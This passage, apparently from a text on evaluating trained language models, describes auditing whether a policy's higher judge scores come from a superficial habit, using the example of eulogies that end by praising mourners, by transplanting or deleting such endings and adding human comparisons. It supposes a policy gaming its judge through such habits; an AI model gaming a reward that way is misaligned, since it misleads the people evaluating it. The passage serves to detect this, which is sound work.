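For other habits, the trainer can add and remove features, as in an audit of a judge, but also have people compare the results. If the final policy often ends eulogies by praising the mourners, the trainer can delete those endings and add similar ones to the original model's eulogies. If the original model's eulogies then score as well as the final policy's, the training probably taught little more than the ending. If the final policy's eulogies still win without those endings, and readers also prefer them, the policy has probably learned something about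 writing eulogies.
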